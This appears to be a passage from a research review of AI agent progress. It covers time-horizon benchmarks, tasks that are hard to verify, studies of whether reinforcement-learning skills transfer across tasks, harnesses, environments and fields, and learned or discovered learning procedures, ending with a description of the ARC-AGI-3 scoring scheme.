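|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The length of tasks that agents could complete with 50% success grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. This is slower than METR's 3.6-month doubling time but still fast. The length of tasks they could complete with 80% success hardly changed.

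This difference helps explain a much more pessimistic reading of the same data. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's internal horizons at 80% success with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Faisal, these internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

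Naam is right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how long agents can work reliably inside these companies. The exact ratios deserve less weight, because Naam converted the benchmark horizons from scores on Epoch's index, and the 16-minute figure is so far below the shortest band in the table that it depends on the shape of the assumed curve. Some real assignments are also impossible, because the idea was mistaken or the data did not exist. If 15% were impossible, an agent that finished 90% of the rest would succeed 76.5% of the time, and its horizon at 80% success would be zero, however capable it was. Researchers also tend to give better agents harder work, which may hide some of the improvement.

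Naam's comparison is also a poor test of whether verifiability limits agents, because much of the work inside these companies is software that can be run and tested. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. Developers can check inference code fairly well by timing it and comparing its output with a slower version's, while deciding whether a training run looks healthy takes more interpretation. The tasks may differ in difficulty for many reasons, but if agents simply succeeded where results are checkable, they should have done better on the inference code than on the monitoring.

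There is less evidence of agents deciding what to research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI sorted its agents' activity between January and August 2026 into six phases of research. Use of agents grew across the phases, but agents rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI wrote that people still set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that AI research as a whole had not sped up significantly, although agents had taken over some parts of it. Agents may rarely plan because they are too weak, or because people keep for themselves the decisions that commit the most money.

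### Progress on tasks that are hard to check

*"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) argues that people who expect hard-to-check tasks to stop progress confuse AI being worse at those tasks with AI not improving quickly at them. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on such tasks.

In the figures above, OpenAI's internal tasks imply a horizon of about 2.2 hours at 50% success, and METR's checkable tasks one of up to 27 hours. The gap is a factor of about 12, or 3.6 doublings. Growing from 2.2 to 27 hours would take 13 months at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months and 18 months at the five-month rate, but by then the horizon on METR's tasks would be longer. If both horizons doubled at the same rate, agents would stay about the same number of months behind on the messier work, and users would still see rapid progress on it. The lag in months would grow only if the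 horizon on messier work doubled more slowly.

Todd's best example of a hard-to-check task is scoring the arguments in LMCA, a benchmark from the non-profit Redwood Research. It contains more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, and measures how closely models' scores for them match experts' scores. Models have improved steadily over three years and would match human experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues. METR also found that models are still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but could not provide a trend.

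Law is a more commercial example. On Harvey LAB, a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Progress was fast but started from a very low level, and a law firm could not yet leave such work to an agent. Todd also cites a threefold rise in spending on AI for law during 2026. He estimates that about 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated, and that these bring in about 10% of revenue. Spending and sales are weaker evidence of ability, since they also rise when a product becomes cheaper or better known.

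One test that Todd cites measures research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as finding the best way to train a model for a particular purpose. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, but the same coding agent did the programming for every model, so a model could not raise its score by writing better code. The score depended on how much computing power the model's experiments needed to reach a given result.

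Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, so it would have needed about 43 hours of computing where the best human attempt needed 100. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This is the strongest evidence against the claim that agents improve only at mathematics and programming, because choosing experiments clearly requires judgement. But a program can measure how well the trained model performs at the end, and the task is far shorter than a research career. METR's evaluation-design task had no such measurement, and the same model only just met the required standard on it. Opus 5.5 can therefore be better than experts at finding the quickest route to a given goal but still worse at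 deciding which goals are worth setting.

A related weakness of all Todd's evidence is that it covers only tasks that somebody has found a way to score. LMCA, for example, measures agreement with experts on existing arguments. It does not show whether a model can produce an important new argument, or recognise one that the experts would wrongly reject. Models may be improving more slowly at tasks for which nobody has devised a good score, and the charts would not show this. Todd accepts that progress in research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be slower than average.

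The table sets the level that models have reached beside the change over time.

| Measure | What decides the score | Level in late 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's checkable tasks | Mostly automatic checks | Horizon of up to 27 hours | Doubles about every 3.6 months |
| OpenAI's 2–4 hour research tasks | Estimated completion without human help | 46% | Up from 23% in seven months |
| METR's evaluation design | METR's staff | No design judged useful; best models at the bar | Clearly below the bar a year earlier |
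| LMCA | Agreement with experts' scores | Below experts | Steady gains over three years |
| Harvey LAB | Completion of legal tasks | About 16% | Up from 0% in eight months |
| TasteVal | Computing power needed to reach a result | 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts | Doubles about every three months |

The word "only" in the claim is wrong, since models have improved on all of these measures. They may still improve more slowly where results are hard to check, but the units differ too much to compare directly. Nobody can say how many doublings of a time horizon equal a rise from 0% to 16% on legal work. The evidence does support the claim that models are weakest, compared with people, on tasks where no outcome shows whether the work succeeded and a person has to judge it.

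Todd gives two reasons to expect further progress on such tasks. One is that verifiability is a matter of degree, so RL still works with slow or imprecise graders but takes longer. The other is that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to the rest. The measures above would look the same in either case, but the work required of developers would differ. If the gains come from imprecise graders, developers have to build one for each kind of judgement, whereas if skills carry over, more tasks in mathematics and programming might be enough.

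## Whether trained skills transfer to new tasks

An agent may be able to share the calendar "bob-projects" with a colleague but fail when asked to share Bob's project calendar. Turing, a company that sells training environments for AI agents, saw this in Calendar Gym, a simulated calendar service with more than 25 tools. In Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026), agents succeeded 89% of the time when a task gave a calendar's exact identifier, but only 41% of the time when it described the calendar in words. Some agents took the first match without checking it, and others made up identifiers. They usually chose the right tool. Of 500 failed tool calls, 51% used the right tool with the wrong arguments, while 23% used the wrong tool.

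Todd's expectation that skills learned on checkable tasks will carry over to other work requires transfer across much larger differences than this.

### Five kinds of shift

A new task can differ from an agent's training in small or large ways, roughly ordered here by size for an agent trained to fix bugs.

| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New instances | The particular task | A similar bug in another project |
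| Harder instances | The number of steps, or how hard the solution is to find | A fault that involves five files |
| New harness | The tools, instructions or memory | The same bug, with different commands for editing files |
| New environment | The available actions and their effects | A faulty database instead of a code repository |
| New field | The knowledge and reasoning required | A contract with a missing clause |

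The order is only approximate, because an agent that easily handles new editing commands may still fail on a very hard bug. Many tests also combine several shifts. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), written by the maintainers of the underlying software, notes that a description in words made the task harder in Calendar Gym because the agent had to find the right calendar. The test ran finished agents on two versions of a task, so it shows how fragile a skill can be but not what any particular training contributed.

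Researchers measure transfer by testing a model before and after training, both on tasks like the ones it trained on and on different ones. If training on bug fixes raises an agent's score by 40 points on bug fixes and by 10 points on scheduling, a quarter of the gain has transferred. This share is a rough guide, because a model that starts at 80% on a task has less room to improve than one that starts at 20%.

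### Harder tasks in a familiar environment

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models with RL in five environments. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and in SearchQA the agent answers questions using a search engine. TextCraft is a text game about crafting items, as in Minecraft. In ALFWorld the agent does household chores in rooms described in text, and BabyAI is a simple grid world. The researchers classed tasks as easy or hard by how well the untrained 7-billion-parameter model did on them. They trained some agents only on easy tasks and others only on hard ones, and tested both on new hard tasks.

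| Score on hard tasks | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

On average, training on easy tasks produced 88% of the gain from training on hard tasks. Part of the reason may be that many hard tasks were hard only because the model didn't know the environment. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, so an agent that has learned which commands work can suddenly do much more. Transfer was weakest in SearchQA, where success depends more on finding and understanding information. Training on easy tasks first and hard ones afterwards raised the TextCraft score further, to 64.0, but in WebShop it did no better than training on easy tasks alone.

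A study of a much larger model found transfer to harder programming work. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) applied RL to Kimi K2.7 Code, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, using 1,700 tasks written by experts. The reward was the share of requested checks that passed, but it fell to zero if the agent broke anything that had worked before. They then tested the model on six outside benchmarks.

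| Benchmark (number of tasks) | Difference from training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (731) | Same format | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE (113) | Larger features to build | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89) | Different harness | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 (74) | Harder tasks, open internet | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 (66) | Revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
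| SWE-Marathon (20) | Builds lasting hours, different harness | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The smallest gain came on the benchmark most like the training tasks, so the skill evidently did not depend on a familiar format. The overall result is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained significant on the benchmarks released after the researchers had collected their training data. The individual figures are less certain, because the gain on SWE-Marathon was only from one solved task to five, and the "before" score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 comes from an outside evaluator. The study also covers only one training run, by Surge AI, which sells this kind of training data.

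The original model's failures help explain why 1,700 tasks were enough. Its median failed attempt on DeepSWE still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. It did most of the work but dropped a requirement or tested only the cases its own code already handled. On tasks it newly solved, the trained model covered the whole request and tested its code against it. The practical gain is large, but it came from finishing work the model could nearly do already.

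### A different harness

A model trained through one harness can come to rely on that harness's commands and prompts. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether training through varied harnesses prevents this. They divided a harness into five components: instructions, tool formats, the feedback it returns, handling of long histories, and working procedure. With three versions of each component, there were 243 possible harnesses. They trained on 18 of these, chosen so that any two versions of different components appeared together exactly twice. For comparison, they trained other models through a single harness, using the same collection of 13,500 office-style tasks and a matched training budget.

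The researchers then ran the models in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial agent harness, which none of the models had trained with. They used two Qwen models, two RL algorithms and three benchmarks, giving 12 comparisons. Training through one harness raised the score in Claude Code by an average of 5.0 points, while training through 18 raised it by 10.8. The variety helped in all 12 comparisons, though in one by less than a tenth of a point.

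In two comparisons, the model scored lower after training through one harness than it had before training. On JobBench-Easy, a set of professional tasks, the smaller model scored 6.8% in Claude Code before training, 5.8% after training through one harness and 14.8% after training through 18. A developer who tested only in the training harness would have seen an improvement and missed the decline elsewhere.

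This is unusually well-controlled evidence about what helps transfer, because the harnesses varied while the tasks and the amount of training stayed the same. But a new harness is a modest change. It alters how an agent edits a spreadsheet but not how spreadsheets work, so the result does not show that agents would cope with an unfamiliar environment.

### A different environment

Xi and colleagues also tested each trained agent in the four environments it was not trained in. The table shows how training changed the 7-billion-parameter model's scores, in points.

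| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

Agents gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment where they trained and 3.4 points in other environments, so about 8% of the gain transferred. In five of the 20 pairings of a training environment with a different test environment, the agent got worse. The results varied widely between pairings. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, more than it raised the SearchQA score. Both environments require searching. The untrained agent tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, whereas the agent trained in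 SearchQA picked out the important details.

In the worst result, the WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on the list. That may be true of this model, but it is not a complete explanation, because the 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since each pairing had only one training run.

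Agents did much better when they trained in several environments in turn. An agent that trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly above the 80.9 of an agent trained only in TextCraft. Its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Training in all five environments in sequence worked about as well as training on a mix of their tasks, although over long sequences agents forgot some of what they had learned in ALFWorld and SearchQA.

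These good results mostly show that one model can hold many skills at once. An agent that trains in WebShop and TextCraft and does well in both has not had to transfer its skills to a new task. This may be enough for a company that can build the environments its customers need, but it helps less when customers have private software or unusual procedures that the company cannot reproduce.

Training in a second environment sometimes improved and sometimes reduced agents' scores in environments they had not trained in. Agents that trained in WebShop and then in a second environment gained 10 to 16 points in TextCraft, compared with 7 points after WebShop alone. But BabyAI did harm even as a second stage, cutting the WebShop score of an agent trained in TextCraft from 38.3 to 23.0. Training in BabyAI before SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than training in the reverse order.

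### From mathematics to other fields

Much of the evidence on new fields concerns models that answer questions without taking actions. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 released RL models with the models they started from, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and knowledge-heavy subjects such as medicine, law and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the fields a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in other fields. A few very large changes affect both averages, but the medians show the same pattern, with a gain of 1.7 points and a loss of 2.5. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the fields they had trained on.

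The 18 models differed in many ways, so Hu and colleagues also trained three versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a single field. Training on mathematics improved programming, but training on either one made the model worse at knowledge-heavy questions. They attribute this to the kind of reasoning involved, since mathematics and programming both proceed by exact steps, while a legal question may require weighing conflicting evidence in a long document. The gap between trained and untrained fields widened as training went on.

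The study's results on knowledge-heavy training are harder to interpret. The model trained on those subjects improved at mathematics but got worse at knowledge-heavy questions, so the training may have failed. Some test scores were also suspiciously low. A released model trained on finance fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, whose medical questions call for "yes", "no" or "maybe". Random guessing would do far better, so both versions were probably failing to answer in the required form.

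In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) got a much more favourable result for RL. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics alone, either by having it imitate a larger model's correct solutions or by RL. Each row below averages four benchmarks.

| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
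| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning (such as conversation and following instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Imitation and RL produced similar gains in mathematics, but imitation cut the score on tasks that need little reasoning by more than half, while RL raised it. One planning benchmark strongly affects the middle row, since scores on it rose from 10.7 to more than 65 with either method. Without that benchmark, imitation raised the average on other reasoning by only about 1 point, and RL raised it by about 10.

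This result is much better than the one in *Breaking Barriers* partly because the two studies started with different models. Huan and colleagues used a model that had only been pretrained, and such models often ramble or answer in the wrong format. Training on mathematics could teach it to reason and answer clearly, which would help on almost any test. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Breaking Barriers* had already learned this from DeepSeek-R1's answers, so it had less to gain in this way.

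A later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, presented at ICML 2026, adds comparisons that separate the effect of RL from the effect of training a model on its own attempts. The comparisons suggest that skills transfer mainly because the model trains on its own attempts, whether the training signal comes from RL or from supervised learning. A developer could therefore get much of this benefit without RL, for example with a method like DAgger.

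The likely reason is that a model's own attempts consist of text it was already likely to produce, so learning from them requires only small changes. A teacher's text contains many words the model would rarely produce, and making these more likely can disturb unrelated skills. The 2025 experiments partly support this explanation, since RL changed the model's word probabilities less than imitation did. But a measure of change in the model's internal activity fits it less well. On tasks that need little reasoning, this measure was almost the same after RL (36.9) as after imitating long solutions (38.2), although the model scored 53.2 after RL and 21.1 after imitation.

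### From office work to software

Surge AI ran a more direct test with agents. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web pages. A successful attempt usually took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line work, rose from 44.9% to 47.7%, and its score on 40 new office tasks rose from 10.0% to 27.5%.

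The gain on SWE-Bench Pro was a third of the gain on office tasks, a far larger share than in the experiments with five small environments. With 731 problems in the benchmark, a gain this size is also too large to be explained by which problems happened to be selected. But the researchers completed only one full training run, so nobody knows how much the result would vary between runs. Surge also has a commercial interest in showing that its office tasks have wide benefits.

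The experiment does not show that RL produced the transfer. The model rarely solved the office tasks at first, so the researchers began by training it to imitate 3,000 successful trajectories from another model, Kimi K2.6. They then applied RL but did not compare the two stages. The model may have learned good working habits from Kimi and used them on software. RL may have added others, since its reward gave partial credit for each requirement the agent met. Low-scoring attempts also received a minimum reward, which was higher when the agent made more tool calls and when it finished normally. This may have taught the agent to keep going.

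The model worked differently on software after this training. Across the 731 SWE-Bench Pro problems, the share of attempts that included a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The average number of added lines fell from 416 to 112, and the agent spent less time rereading information it had found. It also succeeded more often, which matters because shorter code is not always better.

Training can also transfer to new tasks through a general tool. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a simple virtual computer, called LLM-in-Sandbox, with a command line and a file editor. Strong models often used it well without any extra training. GPT-5's mathematics score rose from 87.8% to 97.9% because it could run calculations. A small Qwen model's score fell from 46.0% to 32.5% because it could not use the computer effectively.

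The researchers then used RL on ordinary reading tasks, but put the background documents in files so that the model had to search for them. They report that this improved performance in every field they tested, including science and software engineering. Weaker models, which had done worse with the computer than without it, did much better with it after training. Models also improved at answering without the computer, apparently because they had learned to break problems down and check their answers. Much of this is easier to achieve than transfer between unrelated environments, because every task used the same computer and an agent that learned to search files and run programs could apply those skills directly.

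### Hacking skill without hacking data

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot made its model Kimi K3.1 Pro available in its apps and said it would publish the weights for anyone to download by 4 November. To limit misuse, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. It also trained a version with that material included, so comparing the two can show how much of a skill remains when the most obvious training data for it is removed.

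*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from an in-house test in which models had to exploit real software flaws. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 90.5% of the tasks without the cuts to its hacking skills and 81% as released, while the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3.

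K3.1 Pro has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3, and Moonshot did not repeat pretraining, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026). It instead greatly increased the compute for later training, especially RL across hundreds of fields at once. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that the company removed security material from mid-training and RL but kept general programming tasks. Most of the new hacking ability therefore seems to have come from training on other material. Finding a flaw in a program draws on the same skills as fixing one, such as reading unfamiliar code and testing a guess about what it does.

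The case is weaker evidence for transfer to a distant field, because hacking is a branch of programming and the model could still draw on whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Moonshot's filter may also have missed some relevant material. The comparison with K3 doesn't show which part of the later training mattered, because Moonshot changed many things at once. The 9.5-point difference between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is a cleaner measure, but it comes from one test that Moonshot designed and ran itself.

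The result means that a developer can't count on removing a dangerous skill by deleting the data that directly teaches it, because the general training that makes an agent good at repairing software may restore most of the skill.

### Why the results differ

The table compares gains on the kind of task each model trained on with gains on other kinds.

| Training and test | Gain on trained kind (points) | Gain on other kind (points) |
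|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks to hard tasks, same environment (Xi) | 45.0* | 39.7 |
| One environment to four others (Xi) | 41.5 | 3.4 |
| Office work to SWE-Bench Pro (Mehta) | 17.5 | 5.8 |
| Mathematics to other reasoning, RL (Huan) | 26.1 | 20.8 |
| Mathematics to all other fields, RL (Hu) | 3.1 | −1.8 |

*Gain on hard tasks from training on hard tasks.

Training on office work helped more with software than training in one text game helped with another, even though the two games are more alike. Some other difference between the studies must therefore matter, and the obvious candidate is model size. The agents in Xi's experiments had 3 or 7 billion parameters, while Surge's had 122 billion and 1 trillion. A larger model knows more from pretraining, so it has more knowledge to apply when it learns a better way of working.

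Comparisons within the studies don't support this explanation. Xi's larger model gained 3.4 points in new environments and the smaller one gained 3.3. In the harness experiment, training through 18 harnesses raised scores in Claude Code by 11.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 9.9 for the 30-billion-parameter one. Hu and colleagues found that larger models improved more in their training fields than elsewhere. None of these models had more than 32 billion parameters, so size could still matter a great deal above that. Testing this would require giving the same training to a small model and a very large one.

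Variety has better support. Each of Xi's agents trained in one environment, where a trick that worked only there could earn rewards on every task. Surge's office collection had 27 categories of task, so a trick that suited one spreadsheet tool would have helped with only a small part of the training. The harness experiment is the best evidence, because it varied the number of harnesses and held the rest of the training constant. It does not show whether variety in environments has the same effect, which matters because it affects how many environments developers need to build.

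Task length may also affect transfer. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, argue that long jobs in any field require an agent to choose the right next goal, keep track of the situation, remember the larger purpose and check the result. An agent that recommends which software subscriptions to cancel can fail by overlooking a contract that renews next week, much as a coding agent can fail by overlooking a requirement. The paper also cites an analysis of four environments, which found that skills transferred more when training had richer observations and longer attempts, while realism and surface similarity to the new task mattered less.

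The failures in Xi's paper fit this account. After RL on short tasks, agents in every environment tended to trust their first conclusion without checking further, and this error made up more than 10% of failures. Their training may have rewarded quick, direct action. In BabyAI, the smaller model's average number of turns fell from 10.8 to 4.2 after training on easy tasks. Taking fewer turns is an improvement in a grid world but could be a bad habit in a large codebase.

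Ritchie and colleagues describe the link between long tasks and transfer as a hypothesis. Their evidence for the four habits has a weakness, because they looked mainly at tasks that the original model failed and the trained model solved. A successful attempt usually looks better organised than a failed one, whatever caused the success. Examining tasks that the original model solved and the trained model failed would help check for this bias. The figures for all 731 problems avoid it, but they show the share of attempts with a formal test rising by 36 percentage points and the success rate by only 6, so most of the extra testing probably did not turn a failure into a success.

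Researchers could find out how much checking matters by telling the original model to write and run a test before it finishes. If that instruction alone raised its score by nearly 6 points, the office training would have taught it little about software work beyond what a sentence in the prompt could. If the score hardly moved, the improvement would have to come from something harder to put in a prompt, such as knowing what to test.

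## Learning procedures that work across domains

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, can train one network to play chess and another to play Go better than any person, but the chess network is hopeless at Go. Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, uses this example in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) to distinguish a trained network's skill from the learning procedure that produced it. Skills often carry over poorly, as they did when Xi and colleagues moved their small agents to new environments. Forethought argues that learning procedures carry over very well. Engineers developed the Transformer, the network design behind language models, for text, but it also works for images, audio and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, and people now use it to study string theory.

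These examples make the argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because researchers remember the procedures that spread and forget those that worked on only one problem. But if an agent could learn any new job quickly, it would matter much less whether its old skills transferred. How quickly an agent learns depends on its learning procedure's sample efficiency, which is how little experience the procedure needs to reach a given level of performance. A procedure that needs 10,000 attempts could work in every field and still be useless for a job where each attempt takes a day, because learning the job would take about 27 years.

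### A procedure that people designed

AlphaZero starts with the rules of a game and a network with random weights. For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability and predicts the result of the game. Before each move, the program tries out hundreds of continuations, concentrating on those the network rates highly. This search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and training then reduces this error for each position:

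error = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the game's result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the result the network predicted. p(a) is the probability the network gave to move a, and π(a) is the share of its effort the search spent on that move. If the network gave a knight move 10% and the search spent 60% of its effort on it, training raises the network's probability from 10% towards 60%. The improved network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats.

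AlphaZero's procedure isn't specific to chess, but it needs exact rules and a clear result. Richard Sutton makes a similar point in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview. A Go program can plan ahead because its designers already know what every move does. An agent negotiating a contract has no exact rules for predicting the other side's reply. The procedure therefore generalises much better across board games than across jobs.

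Reinforcement learning needs a great deal of experience. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, mentions that AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours. In its full nine-hour run, it played about 44 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for 20 years would play 73,000, about one six-hundredth as many. DeepMind could generate that many games because it ran them in parallel on thousands of chips, which is impossible for most work outside a computer.

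### Procedures found by search

People also designed PPO and GRPO, but a computer can search for such update rules. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) built candidate rules from simple mathematical operations and tested them on small control tasks and grid worlds. Starting from scratch, the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a classic method that corrects each prediction using the one that follows it. Starting from DQN, the algorithm behind DeepMind's early Atari agents, it found two variants that also did well on new tasks, including Atari games. The resulting formulas were readable and resembled recent human fixes for DQN's known tendency to overestimate future rewards.

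*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) left more of the learning rule to the search. Human-designed rules usually train an agent to predict its future reward. Here, the agent produced a list of numbers with no fixed meaning, and the search determined both what they should predict and how to learn from them. A rule discovered on toy tasks was competitive with human-designed algorithms on a much harder benchmark.

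In 2025, Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind scaled this approach up in DiscoRL. Their procedure has one learning process inside another:

1. Many agents learn to play different games, all using the current update rule.
2. After they have learned for a while, the program measures how well they play.
3. It calculates how a small change to the rule would have improved those results, and makes that change.
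4. The agents continue with the new rule, and fresh agents replace them from time to time.

The rule discovered on 57 Atari games beat existing rules on those games. It also outperformed several leading algorithms on benchmarks not used to discover it, which is what matters for a general procedure.

Finding DiscoRL's best Atari rule took about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion in total, according to *GREMLIN* (2026), which follows the same procedure with smaller agents and randomly generated games. GREMLIN used 224.8 million steps in total, about 150 times fewer, partly because its agents learned for at most a million steps before the program replaced them, whereas DiscoRL's learned for 20 million to 200 million. Judging rules over such short periods may favour those that produce quick gains and then stall, and GREMLIN did not establish that its agents had finished learning.

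Developers need to discover the update rule only once, since they can reuse it on new games. But each new agent still starts with random weights and needs millions of steps to learn its game. A better update rule reduces that number, but the reduction would have to be enormous for an agent to learn a new game in the few minutes a person takes.

### Procedures learned inside a network

A network can also learn how to learn, so that it adapts to a new task without changing its weights. DeepMind researchers demonstrated this in 2022 using algorithm distillation. They recorded the whole training history of ordinary RL agents and trained a Transformer to predict each next action from everything that came before it. In one task, an agent looks for a hidden goal in a dark room. It wanders at first in these histories and later walks straight to the goal, so the network has to learn how experience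 changes behaviour to continue them correctly. When the researchers put the network in a new room, it explored, found the goal and then returned to it directly. It could also learn faster than the agents it had imitated, because the researchers could leave out some of the attempts in each history so that improvement took fewer steps.

DeepMind's AdaptiveAgent (2023) learned to adapt through RL instead of imitation. It trained on a vast range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, with several tries at each task and a memory that lasted from one try to the next. Because the reward covered all the tries together, the agent could increase its total reward by using an early try to find out how the task worked. It adapted to new tasks within minutes, about as fast as people did.

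Language models acquire a similar ability, in-context learning, without anyone setting out to teach it. Their pretraining text is full of patterns, such as a list of worked examples followed by a new problem, and a model that picks up a pattern can better predict how it continues. Forethought thinks in-context learning is already much more sample-efficient and flexible than training from scratch.

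*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, December 2026) describes an agent that tests guesses about the rules of an unfamiliar game with short batches of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to files, which it can still use after its context window fills up. The model's weights don't change in response to the test games. Algorithm distillation required training a network to learn from its own history, whereas this agent applies the scientific method because its model has knowledge of experiments and its instructions include keeping records.

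### Unfamiliar games as a test

Frieder's agent played ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark built to measure how much experience an agent needs in a game it has never seen. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games, 110 of them private, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so they rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

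The score counts actions in the game, and thinking is free. For each completed level:

level score = (human baseline actions / agent's actions)²

The ratio cannot exceed 1.15, so one shortcut cannot dominate the result. Later levels count for more. The table shows an agent that plays as efficiently as the human baseline on two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and then gets stuck.

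| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | not completed | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | not reached | 0% | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the agent's score for this game is 3.75/15, or 25%. An agent that finished every level with twice the baseline number of actions would also score 25%, so the benchmark heavily penalizes agents that succeed by trying everything.

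To set the baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for each level is the median result among the people who completed it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two testers finished each one. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48%.

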